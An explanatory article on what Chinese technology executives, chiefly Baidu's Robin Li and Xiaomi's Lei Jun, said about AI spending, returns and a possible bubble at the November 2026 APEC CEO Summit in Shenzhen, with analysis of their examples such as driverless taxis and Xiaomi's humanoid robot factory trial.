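# What Chinese technology executives said about an AI bubble at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

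## What was the summit, and why was an AI bubble being discussed?

The APEC CEO Summit is a yearly conference of business leaders held alongside the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including China, the United States, Japan, Russia and Indonesia. The 2026 summit took place on 17 and 18 November in Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics industry. On the first day, the heads of several Chinese technology companies discussed how AI's earnings compared with its cost. Robin Li, who runs the internet company Baidu, warned that an "AI bubble" could become real if the companies that use AI do not earn more from it. Broadly, an AI bubble is spending on AI, or a price for AI companies, beyond what later income from AI can justify. People use the phrase for at least three different worries, and a different one from Li's had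 been moving stock markets that month.

### APEC and the Shenzhen summit

APEC calls its members "economies" because not all of them are states. Hong Kong, for example, has its own seat. APEC's decisions are not legally binding, and its influence comes from its size. Its members produce 61% of world GDP and account for nearly half of world trade in goods and services, according to *雷军，紧张了* (2026), an article in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). The business summit dates from 1996, according to *曾毓群、李彦宏、王兴兴、王传福、雷军、董明珠、李东生等参会* (2026), an article on the agenda from the Guangdong news service 南方+. The 2026 summit was to issue a "Shenzhen Initiative" with proposals for the political leaders, the first outcome document of its kind in the summit's 30 years.

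The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a state-backed body, hosted the summit, having taken over the role at the 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea (CCPIT, 2025). The council expected more than 2,000 delegates at the Qianhai International Convention Center, from all 21 member economies and 13 others, including Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, according to *2026年APEC工商领导人峰会将举行 这些亮点不容错过* (潘, 王 and 杨, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. According to the same report, the companies represented would include 115 of the world's 500 largest, and US companies formed the largest foreign group, at nearly a fifth. More than 130 companies came from Shenzhen, according to *China’s tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026).

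The summit's panels began on 17 November, which many outlets gave as the opening date, but the formal opening ceremony was on 18 November. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote that morning, 谢 (2026) reported in *抢抓机遇 以科技创新深度参与亚太合作* for the Southern Metropolis Daily. The executives had made their remarks about AI before his speech, so they were not responding to it. The leaders' meeting ran on 18 and 19 November, dates that China Daily (2025) had published the previous December.

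### Who spoke about AI, and in which session

The first day consisted of a business dialogue and seven panels. Only one panel had AI in its title, "Building an open and inclusive AI innovation ecosystem". The other six covered connectivity, sustainable development, an Asia-Pacific free-trade area, the digital economy, the combined digital and green transition, and the Greater Bay Area, which is Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities of Guangdong province. AI also came up in several of these. *如何让AI惠及更多人，十余位企业家支招* (林, 2026), a Beijing News report on the day, called AI the number one buzzword of the whole event.

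Robin Li appears to have spoken twice, first at the business dialogue in the morning. 财新网's *AI应用带来合作机遇 亚太商界呼吁以信任应对风险* (2026), a report that the business news site Caixin posted at 10:35, includes a photograph of Li on stage with Robin Zeng (Zeng Yuqun), founder and chairman of the battery maker CATL; Simon Trott, who heads the mining company Rio Tinto; and Suzanne Clark of the US Chamber of Commerce. Zeng asked Li during the dialogue whether AI models were good enough yet.

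Li's other appearance was on the AI panel, with Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Unitree. *李彦宏警告AI泡沫风险* (凤凰网科技, 2026), posted at 13:20 by the technology desk of the Phoenix news site, places the bubble remark in this session. So does *最激动人心、最具创造力、最紧迫* (高, 2026), a Xinhua account that 高 edited for a Hangzhou newspaper. According to Xinhua, the discussion began with each guest picking a superlative for AI in 2026. Wang picked "most exciting", while Li picked "most urgent" and brought up the bubble when explaining his choice.

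The morning dialogue and the AI panel were separate sessions, although 凤凰卫视's *AI模型够好了吗* (2026), a Phoenix TV report, presents Li's exchange with Zeng and Wang's comments on robots together under the topic of AI and innovation. Wang is not in Caixin's photograph of the morning dialogue, and Xinhua did not name Zeng among the guests on the AI panel.

Lei Jun, who founded and runs Xiaomi, spoke in the afternoon. Xiaomi makes phones and electric cars and has worked on robots for about six years. Securities Times reporters saw Lei, who was due to speak on the digital economy panel, arrive at about 2:30 pm (证券时报, 2026, *记者手记：在深圳看见亚太合作的蓬勃脉动*). By 7:13 pm the National Business Daily had published Lei's remarks, including the comment that few companies make money from AI (杨, 2026, *小米雷军：在AI这一轮循环里，真正实现商业闭环*).

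Li Dongsheng, founder and chairman of TCL, which makes televisions, display panels and solar equipment, sat on the Greater Bay Area panel. The fullest account of that session, 封面新闻's *李东生出席2026年APEC工商领导人峰会* (2026), reads like text from TCL's press office. That is a reason to be careful with its claims about TCL's results, but it gives little reason to doubt its list of who was on stage.

| Session on 17 November | Speakers whom press reports name |
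| --- | --- |
| Business dialogue (morning) | Robin Li (Baidu), Robin Zeng (CATL), Simon Trott (Rio Tinto), Suzanne Clark (US Chamber of Commerce) |
| AI innovation ecosystem (before 13:20) | Robin Li, Wang Xingxing (Unitree), Liao Lin (Industrial and Commercial Bank of China), Mohamed Kande (PwC), the chief executive of Mastercard |
| Digital economy (afternoon) | Lei Jun (Xiaomi) |
| Greater Bay Area (afternoon) | Li Dongsheng (TCL), Dong Mingzhu (Gree), Zhou Jian (UBTech), Pansy Ho (Shun Tak), and the heads of the insurers China Life and AIA |
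| Sustainable development (ended by about 15:15) | Wang Chuanfu (BYD) |

Of the companies introduced in the table, Gree makes air conditioners, UBTech makes humanoid robots and BYD makes electric cars. Two more Chinese technology executives spoke about their fields that day: Fang Rong, who chairs the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and Han Bicheng, founder of BrainCo, which develops devices that connect the brain to a computer. Judging by the coverage, some of the best-known Chinese technology executives attended only to listen. 看看新闻's *APEC工商领导人峰会，马化腾、王传福、王兴、雷军排排坐* (2026) places Ma Huateng of Tencent and Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan in the audience on 18 November, and neither is on its list of panellists.

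Most of these executives run manufacturers rather than AI developers. Their companies make batteries, cars, phones, screens or robots, and they mainly buy AI or build it into their products. Baidu is the clearest exception because it also sells AI models and cloud computing to other businesses.

### Large models, tokens and computing power

A large model is a general AI model, trained on very large amounts of data, that other people can use to build many different products. Training is a big cost that comes before the first sale, and every use of the model after that costs money too. Sellers measure use in tokens, which are small units of text or other data (a short English word is often one token, a long one may be several), and they usually charge by the million. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. It uses far more tokens than a chatbot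 that answers one question, because the model has to process the earlier steps again at each new step.

Computing power means the chips and data centres needed to train and use AI models, whether a company buys or rents them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Chinese firms cannot buy GPUs freely. On the morning of the speeches, Caixin's news round-up led with new US limits on GPU exports to Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Caixin said the limits blocked China's access to computing power.

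When a factory buys an AI product, such as a system that spots defects on a production line, the product's maker pays a model developer for tokens, the developer pays a data centre for computing power, and the data centre pays for chips. Investors and lenders can put in money at any point and keep this arrangement going for years, but the income eventually has to come from businesses like the factory or from consumers.

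### Three meanings of "bubble"

The most common meaning of "AI bubble" concerns share prices. A share is worth its portion of the company's future earnings, discounted for the wait and the risk. Suppose investors pay 60 times a chip company's yearly profit, while a mature chip company sells for 15 times. The first company's profit then has to quadruple before today's price looks ordinary. If profit only doubles, the shares were overpriced, even though the company stayed profitable and grew quickly.

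A bubble can also come from companies building capacity ahead of demand. A data centre costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy, so one that runs at 40% of capacity has twice the building and chip cost per token of one that runs at 80%. Waiting for customers is also a poor strategy, because newer chips keep making the old ones less competitive. This kind of bubble can happen without a stock market, because governments and banks can also pay for empty data centres.

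In the remaining sense of "bubble", companies pay for AI and their staff use it, but the companies' revenue and profit do not change. Li used the word this way in Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026) has the same emphasis. Phoenix's technology desk put more stress on the industry's heavy spending on computing power, which overlaps with the worry about capacity.

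AI share prices and data centre use don't always reflect whether customers are benefiting from the technology. Suppose a manufacturer spends 10 million yuan a year on AI and gains 6 million from it. The seller books 10 million in revenue, the data centre is busy, and the seller's shares may well go up. Someone who looked only at share prices and data centres would see a healthy industry, because the loss of 4 million is in the manufacturer's accounts. If the manufacturer cancels, the seller and its investors lose money too. AI shares can also fall because borrowing has become more expensive, even while customers are profiting from the technology.

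The Chinese financial press was covering all of these worries. In the week before the summit, Caixin's website (财新网) ran a column on whether the bubble had burst, now that AI hardware shares had plunged and AI application shares had soared. Another of its columns, on Chinese industrial companies, had a headline about spending on AI growing while the positive feedback from it declined. The cover story of Caixin's weekly magazine that week was about money pouring into computing centres.

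### The markets in autumn 2026

Share prices were drawing worldwide attention by mid-November. Shares in AI hardware makers had already fallen sharply by 10 November, when Caixin (财新网) published a column on whether the bubble had burst.

Shares kept falling until the eve of the summit, and chip shares fell more than the wider market. On Monday 16 November, the day before the panels, the National Business Daily's morning briefing reported that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US index, had fallen more than 2% and the Philadelphia index of chip shares more than 5%. The next morning's briefing reported that US shares had fallen again. Caixin had reported on 10 November that the fund manager Fidelity saw the correction in American AI shares spreading to Asia-Pacific markets, where investors trading with borrowed money made the swings larger.

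Nvidia's quarterly results, the first since Jensen Huang left as chief executive, were due on the day of the speeches. AFP's *Head Of China's Baidu Warns of AI 'Bubble' Ahead of APEC Talks* (2026) reported Li's warning alongside those results and the coming talks on AI between China and the United States. The speakers in Shenzhen didn't have the numbers, because Nvidia normally publishes after trading closes in New York, when it is already the next morning in China. Nvidia's sales are good evidence of how much computing power its customers are buying, and its share price is good evidence of what investors expect. Both are of limited help in answering the question Li raised, which is whether a business such as a factory in Guangdong earns more since it started paying for AI.

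## What did Robin Li of Baidu warn about?

Li warned that spending on AI was growing quickly while most companies using it were not earning more, and that fears of a bubble could come true if this continued. Li advised companies to find better uses for AI and to reorganise around them, but did not tell them to cut their spending. Press accounts differ on how strong the warning was, partly because Li spoke at two sessions and in two languages.

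### Li's argument

At the morning business dialogue, Li divided the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, large models and applications. Cloud infrastructure means data centres that other companies can rent. Applications are products, such as driverless taxis, that use a model for a particular purpose. According to Caixin, Li believes the first three layers produce value only when companies and organisations use AI.

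At the AI panel later that morning, Li added that spending had perhaps doubled every year for the past three years, or grown even faster, according to Yicai's *“最激动人心”与“最紧迫”* (2026), the Chinese account behind the Yicai Global article. Doubling every year for three years would be an eightfold increase. Li gave no source for this, and Yicai's account doesn't make clear whether he meant China or the whole world, so it is best to treat the figure as an insider's impression.

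Token use was also growing fast. Li explained that many companies had bought usage quotas for their employees, according to Caixin's report on the panel, *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (2026). Cloud infrastructure rents were rising too.

A shortage of computing power can exist alongside an AI bubble. Rising rents suggest that customers want more computing power than data centres can supply. The day before the speech, the Chinese model developer DeepSeek was also citing a lack of capacity as its users ran into chat limits, according to a headline on the site that published TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026). But the staff quotas show how some demand could be temporary. If a company with 1,000 employees buys each of them 200 yuan of tokens a month, it adds 2.4 million yuan a year to demand, whether or not the employees do anything useful with the tokens. If the company sees no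 benefit and lets the quotas lapse, that demand disappears, and data centres that expanded to meet it are left with spare capacity.

Li said competition was fiercest in the lower layers and described it with the slang word 卷 (*juan*), which refers to a contest where everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Five days earlier, he had said that new models came out almost every day in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026). The frequent releases give customers better models to choose from but are expensive for developers.

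Li said that AI applications had spread less than expected, but he did not say by how much. He also said that most companies had seen no clear gain in revenue or profit from using AI. His whole argument depends on this second claim, and the press accounts include no survey or other figures from him to support it.

### How strong was the warning?

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes Li as saying that the concern about a bubble "could well become a reality" if "we fail to address this". Yicai's Chinese quotation has 有可能, which is closer to "might" than to "could well". Li spoke Chinese at one session and English at the other, according to The Paper's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026), the fullest account of both. He probably made the bubble remark in Chinese, because it came on the panel with Wang Xingxing, while the morning dialogue had two foreign executives and a moderator from CGTN, China's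 international broadcaster. If so, the English quotation is a translation, and slightly stronger than the original.

Caixin's paraphrase is more of a problem because it would imply that the bubble already exists. It says that AI "has a bubble" if most companies use the technology without increasing their profits, and Li had just said that most companies were not seeing clear gains. In the direct quotations in Yicai and The Paper, Li says that AI might become a bubble if nobody solves the problem. The quotations are better evidence than a paraphrase, and they fit better with the rest of what he said.

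Li said that most companies are not earning noticeably more, and he predicted what would follow if that lasted. AFP opened its story with the first statement. The prediction is hard to test because Li set no deadline. If AI companies are still growing in 2028, their customers may have started to profit, or investors may have been willing to wait.

Li chose "most urgent" to describe AI in 2026. In both Yicai and The Paper, the urgent task is to find uses that really suit AI and bring in revenue and profit, so the phrase doesn't imply that he expected a crash soon.

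Much of what Li said that day was optimistic. He called AI an "inevitable trend", according to AsiaOne, and Phoenix's technology desk reported that he expected AI to make up a growing share of Baidu's revenue. He also said countries should use policy to reduce AI's risks rather than hold back because of them. In The Paper's account of the panel, Li urged everyone to start using the most advanced AI as early as possible, which suggests he did not think the technology itself was overrated.

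### Electric motors and the assembly line

Li thought companies needed to change how they work as well as find the right uses for AI. When the discussion turned to how small and medium-sized companies could benefit, he compared AI to electricity. Factories had electric motors before anyone had invented the assembly line, he said, and in that period electricity added little to GDP. Large models are already powerful, in his view, but a company that keeps its old way of working will struggle to profit from them.

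In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was, which saved some money but didn't change how people worked. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事*, a column very favourable to Baidu, gives Ford's Model T line of 1913 as the point when factory organisation caught up with the motor.

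Li had made the same comparison on 12 November at Baidu World, the company's annual conference in Beijing. He said there that AI had not produced the expected economic benefits because companies had changed the motor without redesigning the factory. He called the redesigned factory an "intelligent organisation" (智能组织), meaning a company that rebuilds its jobs and workflows around AI. In Shenzhen, according to Phoenix, he placed this organisational ability above the application layer. This in effect adds a fifth layer to his four-layer picture.

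Li had also raised the worry about profits in his Beijing speech. Beijing Business Today's *百度要建AI“新工厂”* (2026) opens with him asking why companies spend more and more on tokens without a matching rise in revenue and profit. Neither that article nor Xinhua's account of the conference mentions a bubble. Li had presented the problem to customers as a reason to reorganise, and in Shenzhen he described what it could mean for the whole industry.

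The comparison with electricity explains well how a useful technology can go years without raising profits. It is weaker as a reason for confidence about AI, because we already know that electricity eventually raised profits. A technology that never did would look the same in its early years, with heavy spending and little return.

Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, but AI chips can lose much of their value in a few years. If companies need even ten years to reorganise around AI, many of those who paid for today's data centres could lose their money before the benefits arrive. There could therefore be a bubble even if Li is right about the technology.

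### The intelligent organisation

Li gave three principles for reorganising a company. The first is to remove the boundaries between jobs. Li argued that, with AI's help, one person can fill several roles and complete a task from beginning to end. At Baidu World he had predicted that jobs would eventually merge into two broad types: "builders", who create new things, and "sellers", who deal with other people and win their trust.

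*如何让AI推进智能组织建设* (紫牛新闻, 2026), a report on a Baidu World session about Baidu's own practices, gives an example. Baidu's cloud business used to pass each project between three teams. The sales team knew the customer's industry, the delivery team installed the product, and the development team collected feedback and improved it. Baidu now has "forward-deployed engineers" who do all three, and says they have completed more than 100 projects in industries including finance, energy and carmaking.

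Li's second principle is to record tacit knowledge, what experienced employees know but have never written down. For example, a purchasing manager may know which supplier always delivers late in the rainy season, but an AI system can't take that into account unless someone records it. Li said that once this knowledge was on a company's platform, rivals could not copy, poach or buy it. In these accounts, he didn't say why employees would want to hand over the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

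The last principle is to close the workflow, so that people and several AI agents work on the same process and data passes freely between the steps. The results then go back into the system so it can improve. Li's formula at Baidu World was that "measurable" plus "looping" equals continuous evolution. Measurement is essential because an agent can't improve at a task if nobody can tell good results from bad ones. Measuring the results of a brand campaign, for example, is much harder than measuring delivery times.

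Together the principles suggest why staff quotas might not raise profits. He Junjie, Baidu's senior vice-president for human resources, said at the same conference that the benefits of AI over the past year had mostly stayed with individuals. An employee may draft a contract in one hour instead of four, but if the legal department still takes two weeks to approve it, the customer signs at about the same time as before. According to 雷递网's *李彦宏：换AI新电机只是起点* (2026), Li told the conference that agents had to enter sales, customer service, research and operations, and that companies should not treat AI only as a tool to make individuals more efficient.

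Baidu cited its own use of AI agents as evidence that the principles work. According to Xinhua, the average number of agents active inside the company each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and the number of tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. The company had also recorded more than 20,000 "skills", which it describes as a way to turn one person's experience into an ability of the whole organisation.

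Most of these figures measure how much AI Baidu uses. Li complained that companies use a lot of AI without earning more, so usage figures can't show that Baidu has solved that problem. Baidu's claim from the conference session that output per person in research and development has risen by 40% is more relevant. But 紫牛新闻 doesn't explain how Baidu measures output, and more output doesn't always bring in more money. Beijing Business Today pointed out that Baidu's revenue had fallen by 4% in the second quarter of 2026.

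Baidu also has a commercial reason to recommend reorganisation. Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) attributes Baidu's emphasis on changing how companies work to its efforts to promote its AI agents and attract more users. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and Baidu has made organisational mistakes of its own. It first let each department train its own models, then gave the work to one dedicated team because the duplication was inefficient.

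That admission comes from Yicai's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026), an account of Li's conversation at Baidu World with Yang Yuanqing, who runs the computer maker Lenovo. According to the account, the two men agreed that it was too early to discuss the return on AI spending and that companies should experiment boldly at this stage. Five days later, Li called finding uses that bring in revenue and profit the most urgent task of the year.

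The two positions are partly compatible. A company can reasonably run a small experiment without demanding a profit from it, even though the industry as a whole eventually needs profitable customers. But the bubble Li described in Shenzhen would develop if every company decided it was too early to ask about returns, because spending would keep growing without anyone finding out which uses are profitable.

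### Driverless taxis

Li's main example of a valuable application was the driverless taxi. Baidu's service, Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), covered 28 cities by 12 November and had driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, according to Xinhua. It was running commercially without drivers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. In Shenzhen, Li said it was also testing in Hong Kong, and in London with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. He asked more governments to open their roads.

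A driverless taxi depends on all of Li's lower layers, because it needs chips, cloud infrastructure and models. Li said the software had moved from rules that engineers write by hand to models that learn how to drive, according to HKCNA's *李彥宏、雷軍、王興興都來了！APEC企業大佬共話AI的下一個風口* (2026). He also argued for driverless taxis on safety grounds, saying that more than a million people die on the roads each year and that driverless taxis have a safety record about ten times better than human drivers'.

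The number of deaths is right. The World Health Organization estimates about 1.2 million a year. The "ten times" is much harder to assess. HKCNA and The Paper both report it without a source, and neither makes clear whether it refers to Baidu's cars or to driverless taxis in general, or what kind of crash Li was counting. Xinhua's article gives the distance Baidu's cars have driven but no crash figures.

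If the figure refers to Baidu's fleet, 350 million kilometres is too short a distance for it to be reliable for deaths. Suppose human drivers have about eight road deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the US rate. Over 350 million kilometres, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about 2.8 deaths, a fleet five times safer about 0.6, and a fleet ten times safer about 0.3. Even if Baidu's cars had never been in a fatal crash, that wouldn't show whether they were five or ten times safer.

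Crashes that cause injuries are far more common than fatal ones, so 350 million kilometres could be enough for a good comparison of injury rates. The comparison would have to use similar roads, because a taxi company can choose to operate in districts where driving is easier. It would also have to separate out the kilometres driven with a safety driver on board, which Xinhua's total doesn't do. A tenfold improvement in injury crashes may well be possible, but Li's claim can't be verified without the crash counts, and his company sells this kind of product.

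The Apollo Go example also doesn't quite fit Li's warning, which was about whether AI brings in revenue and profit. Better safety would benefit passengers and everyone else on the road, but the accounts of the speech don't cover whether driverless taxis make money. Apollo Go is also a new service from an AI company, while most of the businesses Li was worried about are ordinary companies that buy AI for work they already do. They couldn't learn much from a successful taxi service about how to earn more from AI. His other examples, faster drug discovery and faster production of short video dramas, are closer to their situation, though he gave no earnings for those either.

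### What Li had said before

Li had preferred applications to models since at least November 2023, when he said at another event in Shenzhen that constantly redeveloping large models was an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*, Fortune). He compared large models to operating systems, saying the world needs only a few but can use millions of applications that run on them. He added that the best of these applications had yet to appear in China or the United States.

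The remark suited Baidu, which had released its own model, Ernie 4.0, the month before and would have gained if other companies had built on it instead of training competing models. But the point about duplicated work was also reasonable, since dozens of Chinese companies were training similar models at the time. Confino quotes a Tencent executive who called it a "war of a hundred models".

In 2023, when hardly any AI applications existed, Li criticised developers who kept building models. By 2026 he was describing a later stage of the same problem. Companies were using AI and buying tokens for their staff, but he said most had little to show for it. His advice had changed from building applications to choosing the right ones and reorganising the company around them.

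Li's argument shifts some of the responsibility from the companies that sell AI to the companies that buy it. If an AI product doesn't raise a customer's profit, the seller can say that the customer failed to reorganise. Sometimes that will be true, but the product may also be too expensive or too unreliable. Li gave much less attention to that possibility in Shenzhen, where he assumed that the models were already powerful enough.

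The comparison with electricity has changed similarly. According to DoNews, the theme of Baidu World in 2016 was "AI is the new Electricity", a promise that AI would power every industry. Ten years later, Li used electricity to explain why the benefits were taking so long to arrive.

Li's view of rival models has softened, or at least Baidu now does business with them. In 2023 he called for fewer models. At Baidu World he complained that there were so many models, at such different prices and of such uneven quality, that customers didn't dare to use them. Baidu's answer was a marketplace where customers can buy tokens from many suppliers. Baidu also released a preview of another large model of its own, Ernie 5.5 Flash, at the conference.

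## What did Lei Jun of Xiaomi say about AI spending and returns?

Lei said that companies were spending very large sums on AI, that it had few workable uses so far, and that relatively few companies were making money from it. He expected the returns to come from AI in physical things, such as phones, cars, factories and robots. None of the main accounts of the speech reports him using the word "bubble".

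### The speech

Lei spoke a few hours after Li's warning. According to the National Business Daily, he began by saying that large models had advanced rapidly for four years and had greatly changed people's lives and work. But as someone who works in AI, he said, he could see that people in the industry had many worries and were very anxious.

Lei said the worries arose because investment was very large, the settings where AI could do useful work were "very limited", and relatively few companies had turned this round of AI into a business that made money. He gave no figures for any of this.

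The rest of the speech was optimistic. Lei called AI a new era that would bring a great many business opportunities, and said it might be worth using AI to reshape every industry.

Much of the Chinese coverage was about how Lei came across on stage. A fan wrote on the social network Weibo that he had seemed a little socially anxious, and Xiaomi's customer service account replied that nerves were normal at such a big international event. "Lei Jun nervous at APEC speech" then became the top trending topic, according to China Newsweek. The magazine speculated that Lei's subject, a technology that has yet to prove itself commercially, may also have made him nervous.

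### The closed commercial loop

Lei used the phrase 商业闭环, or "closed commercial loop". It means a business whose customers pay enough to cover the cost of its AI, so it doesn't depend on new money from investors.

A phone maker might add an AI assistant that costs it 3 yuan a month in tokens for each buyer, or 108 yuan if the buyer keeps the phone for three years. If the assistant lets the maker charge 200 yuan more for the phone, 92 yuan is left to pay for developing it, or 1.84 billion yuan on 20 million phones. If every rival offers a similar assistant and phone prices stay the same, the maker earns 108 yuan less on each phone, however much people like the assistant.

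Lei didn't say which companies he was counting. Li's complaint was about companies that use AI, while Lei's could also cover companies that develop it or build it into products. Chip suppliers may well be among the few that make money, since they get paid whether or not the data centre's customers make a profit.

Lei made many of the points that someone warning of a bubble would make, but he didn't conclude that there was one. HKCNA and 第一现场's *雷军谈AI走向物理世界必出伟大产品* (2026) both quote him at length, but neither uses the word 泡沫 (bubble) or quotes him arguing that companies should spend less. He expected the income to come later.

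### No great AI phone or car yet

Lei said that the past four years had produced no revolutionary AI phone or AI car that could serve as a benchmark for the industry. He was confident that great products would appear in these fields within the next few years.

This was a frank admission from the head of a company that makes phones and cars. Two weeks earlier, Xiaomi had announced that version 4 of its operating system, HyperOS, had completed an AI upgrade across all its products, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026), but Lei evidently doesn't count that as the breakthrough.

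After the session, Lei gave an interview to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Qianjiang Video's *雷军说面对AI能感受到焦虑* (2026) relayed the main points. He repeated that investment was huge and workable uses were few, but described the mood more mildly, saying people in AI could feel "some" anxiety. He expected a "disruptive moment" within three or four years, or by about 2030, and named phones and humanoid robots as fields with a lot of potential. The summary doesn't mention cars.

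Lei didn't explain what a revolutionary AI phone would do, so it will be hard to judge in 2030 whether he was right. Almost any popular phone with new AI features could qualify. A stricter test would be whether people pay more for such a phone or replace their old one sooner because of the AI. If phone makers are still giving the features away to keep up with rivals, they won't yet be earning a return on their AI spending.

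If Lei is right, companies face three or four more years of heavy spending before the products that justify it arrive. A start-up with 18 months of cash can't wait that long, but Xiaomi probably can. It plans to spend more than 200 billion yuan on research and development over the next five years, with AI among the priorities.

### A factory that improves itself

Lei's first example from Xiaomi's own business was manufacturing. He said the company had used AI to improve every step of production and had "completed an unmanned factory". Xiaomi was now considering whether it could turn this into an "industrial agent" (工业智能体), a factory that runs production, finds problems and improves itself without people.

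An automated production line repeats the steps that engineers have programmed. If it starts to scratch one screen in 50 instead of one in 500, an engineer has to find the cause, perhaps a worn gripper, and adjust the settings or replace the part. An industrial agent would detect the scratches, find the cause, adjust the settings and check that the next batch was better.

Xiaomi hasn't built the industrial agent yet. The Beijing News presented it as Xiaomi's next step, but in the quotations Lei says only that the company is "thinking about whether" it can be done. He also didn't say which factory was unmanned. It can't be the whole car plant, because QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), an admiring article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Xiaomi studied assembly workers' movements there to design a robot hand. Xiaomi also has an automated phone factory, which fits the description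 better.

A factory can earn a return on AI even if no customer will pay extra for an AI product. Suppose a phone costs 1,500 yuan to build and AI saves 1% of that by reducing waste and stoppages. A factory making 10 million phones a year would save 150 million yuan, and the AI would pay for itself if it cost less than that. Xiaomi's accounts would show this saving as a lower cost rather than as income from AI, so outsiders could easily miss it. Lei gave no cost or output figures for the unmanned factory, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI there has paid for itself.

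### The eight-hour robot trial

Lei's other example was embodied AI, or AI that controls a physical machine. He said Xiaomi's humanoid robot had recently done an "internship" in the company's factory, where it could work a full eight hours and recharge itself twice. Lei called this performance "very, very outstanding".

Xiaomi had announced the trial on 3 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. QbitAI reported that it used two humanoid robots, which Lei's wording leaves unclear. They sorted side covers for centre consoles in the car factory's final assembly workshop. A driverless cart brought the covers in a bin. The robots picked them out, turned round and pushed each one into a narrow slot in a rack.

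The covers are long, thin pieces of soft plastic that bend, slip and jam. When one got stuck, Xiaomi's robots pulled it back a little, adjusted their wrists and tried again, whereas a conventional robot arm would typically stop and wait for a person to reset it. A small wheeled robot cleared up fallen parts. When one humanoid ran low on battery, it went to the charger while the other kept working at the station. Safety staff stood by throughout but, according to QbitAI, didn't have to step in.

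This was a big advance on what Xiaomi had shown before. In March the robots had worked for three hours at a different station, fitting self-tapping nuts. 辛 (2026) reported in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* that the company released a continuous 15-minute video of the cover-sorting task in July. An eight-hour shift is 32 times as long as that video, so batteries, grippers and software have many more chances to fail.

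The trial is much weaker evidence of how well the robots did the job. Xiaomi didn't publish the number of covers they sorted or their success rate, as the electric car site Electrek pointed out in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). The video runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, so viewers can't easily judge the robots' pace either. Xiaomi said the robots met the station's production needs for the whole day, according to IT之家's *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026), but it didn't say how many cars the factory built that day, which would have made this good evidence.

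Maxam's article also gives a success rate of 98%, but that July figure was for fitting nuts, where human workers do only one percentage point better. For sorting covers, 辛 gives a July rate of 90%. At the nut station, the robots had to keep up with a new car every 76 seconds, or about 380 cars in eight hours. At that pace, if each car needs one cover, a 90% success rate means about 38 failures in a shift, and a 98% rate means about eight. The robots may have improved since July, and a second attempt can fix some failures, but Xiaomi hasn't released the numbers that would show how much either reduces the total.

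The trial also doesn't show whether the robots save money, the question Lei had raised about AI. Suppose each robot costs 300,000 yuan and lasts three years, so that two cost 200,000 yuan a year, and a worker costs 120,000. On one shift a day, the two robots cost more than the worker they replace. On three shifts, they replace three workers and save 160,000 yuan a year. If the factory has to keep one person per shift on standby, a precaution like the one in the trial, it still pays three people and the robots are an extra cost. Real prices and wages will differ, but whether the robots save money depends on how many hours they work and how much supervision they need, and one successful shift is little evidence of either over a year.

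### Could robots outgrow cars?

Lei said that robots would certainly be a huge industry, and that its "imagination" should exceed that of the car industry. In Chinese business talk, 想象力 (imagination) usually means room for growth, so he was describing potential rather than forecasting sales. The claim is still very large, because the world buys roughly 90 million new vehicles a year, and robot makers would have to sell about that many robots each year to match the car industry if a robot cost as much as a car.

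The case for such a market depends on one machine doing many jobs. Lei wrote on Weibo in early November that a humanoid robot could adapt to more jobs and settings without hardware changes, QbitAI reported. A factory that has to buy a new machine for each task will automate only the tasks with enough volume to pay for it. If the same robot can fit nuts in the morning and sort covers in the afternoon, many smaller tasks become worth automating.

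By July, Xiaomi's robots had tried three factory jobs, the third of which was folding empty bins for reuse. Several other Chinese carmakers, including SAIC, Chery and Nio, are also bringing humanoid robots into their factories, but the robots will still have difficulty installing wiring and fitting out cabins in the near term, according to IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026).

Factories alone probably couldn't support an industry bigger than cars, so homes would matter too. Alongside the factory trial, Xiaomi showed a robot on a wheeled base tidying three shared rooms in its staff apartments. It did more than 50 small chores in 32 minutes, such as sweeping crumbs off a table and straightening cushions. Xiaomi's team had prepared it with more than 20 skills for these apartments and several hundred hours of extra training data, some from people controlling the robot remotely on site. A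 family buying a robot couldn't expect that much preparation for its own living room.

Xiaomi is likely to be the first large customer for its own robots. Lei has previously said that the company intends to use humanoid robots in large numbers across its factories within five years, according to Maxam. This gives the robot team a place to test its machines and access to production data that another carmaker might not share. But orders from Xiaomi's own factories wouldn't show that anyone else will pay for the robots, and the business would eventually need outside buyers to achieve a closed commercial loop.

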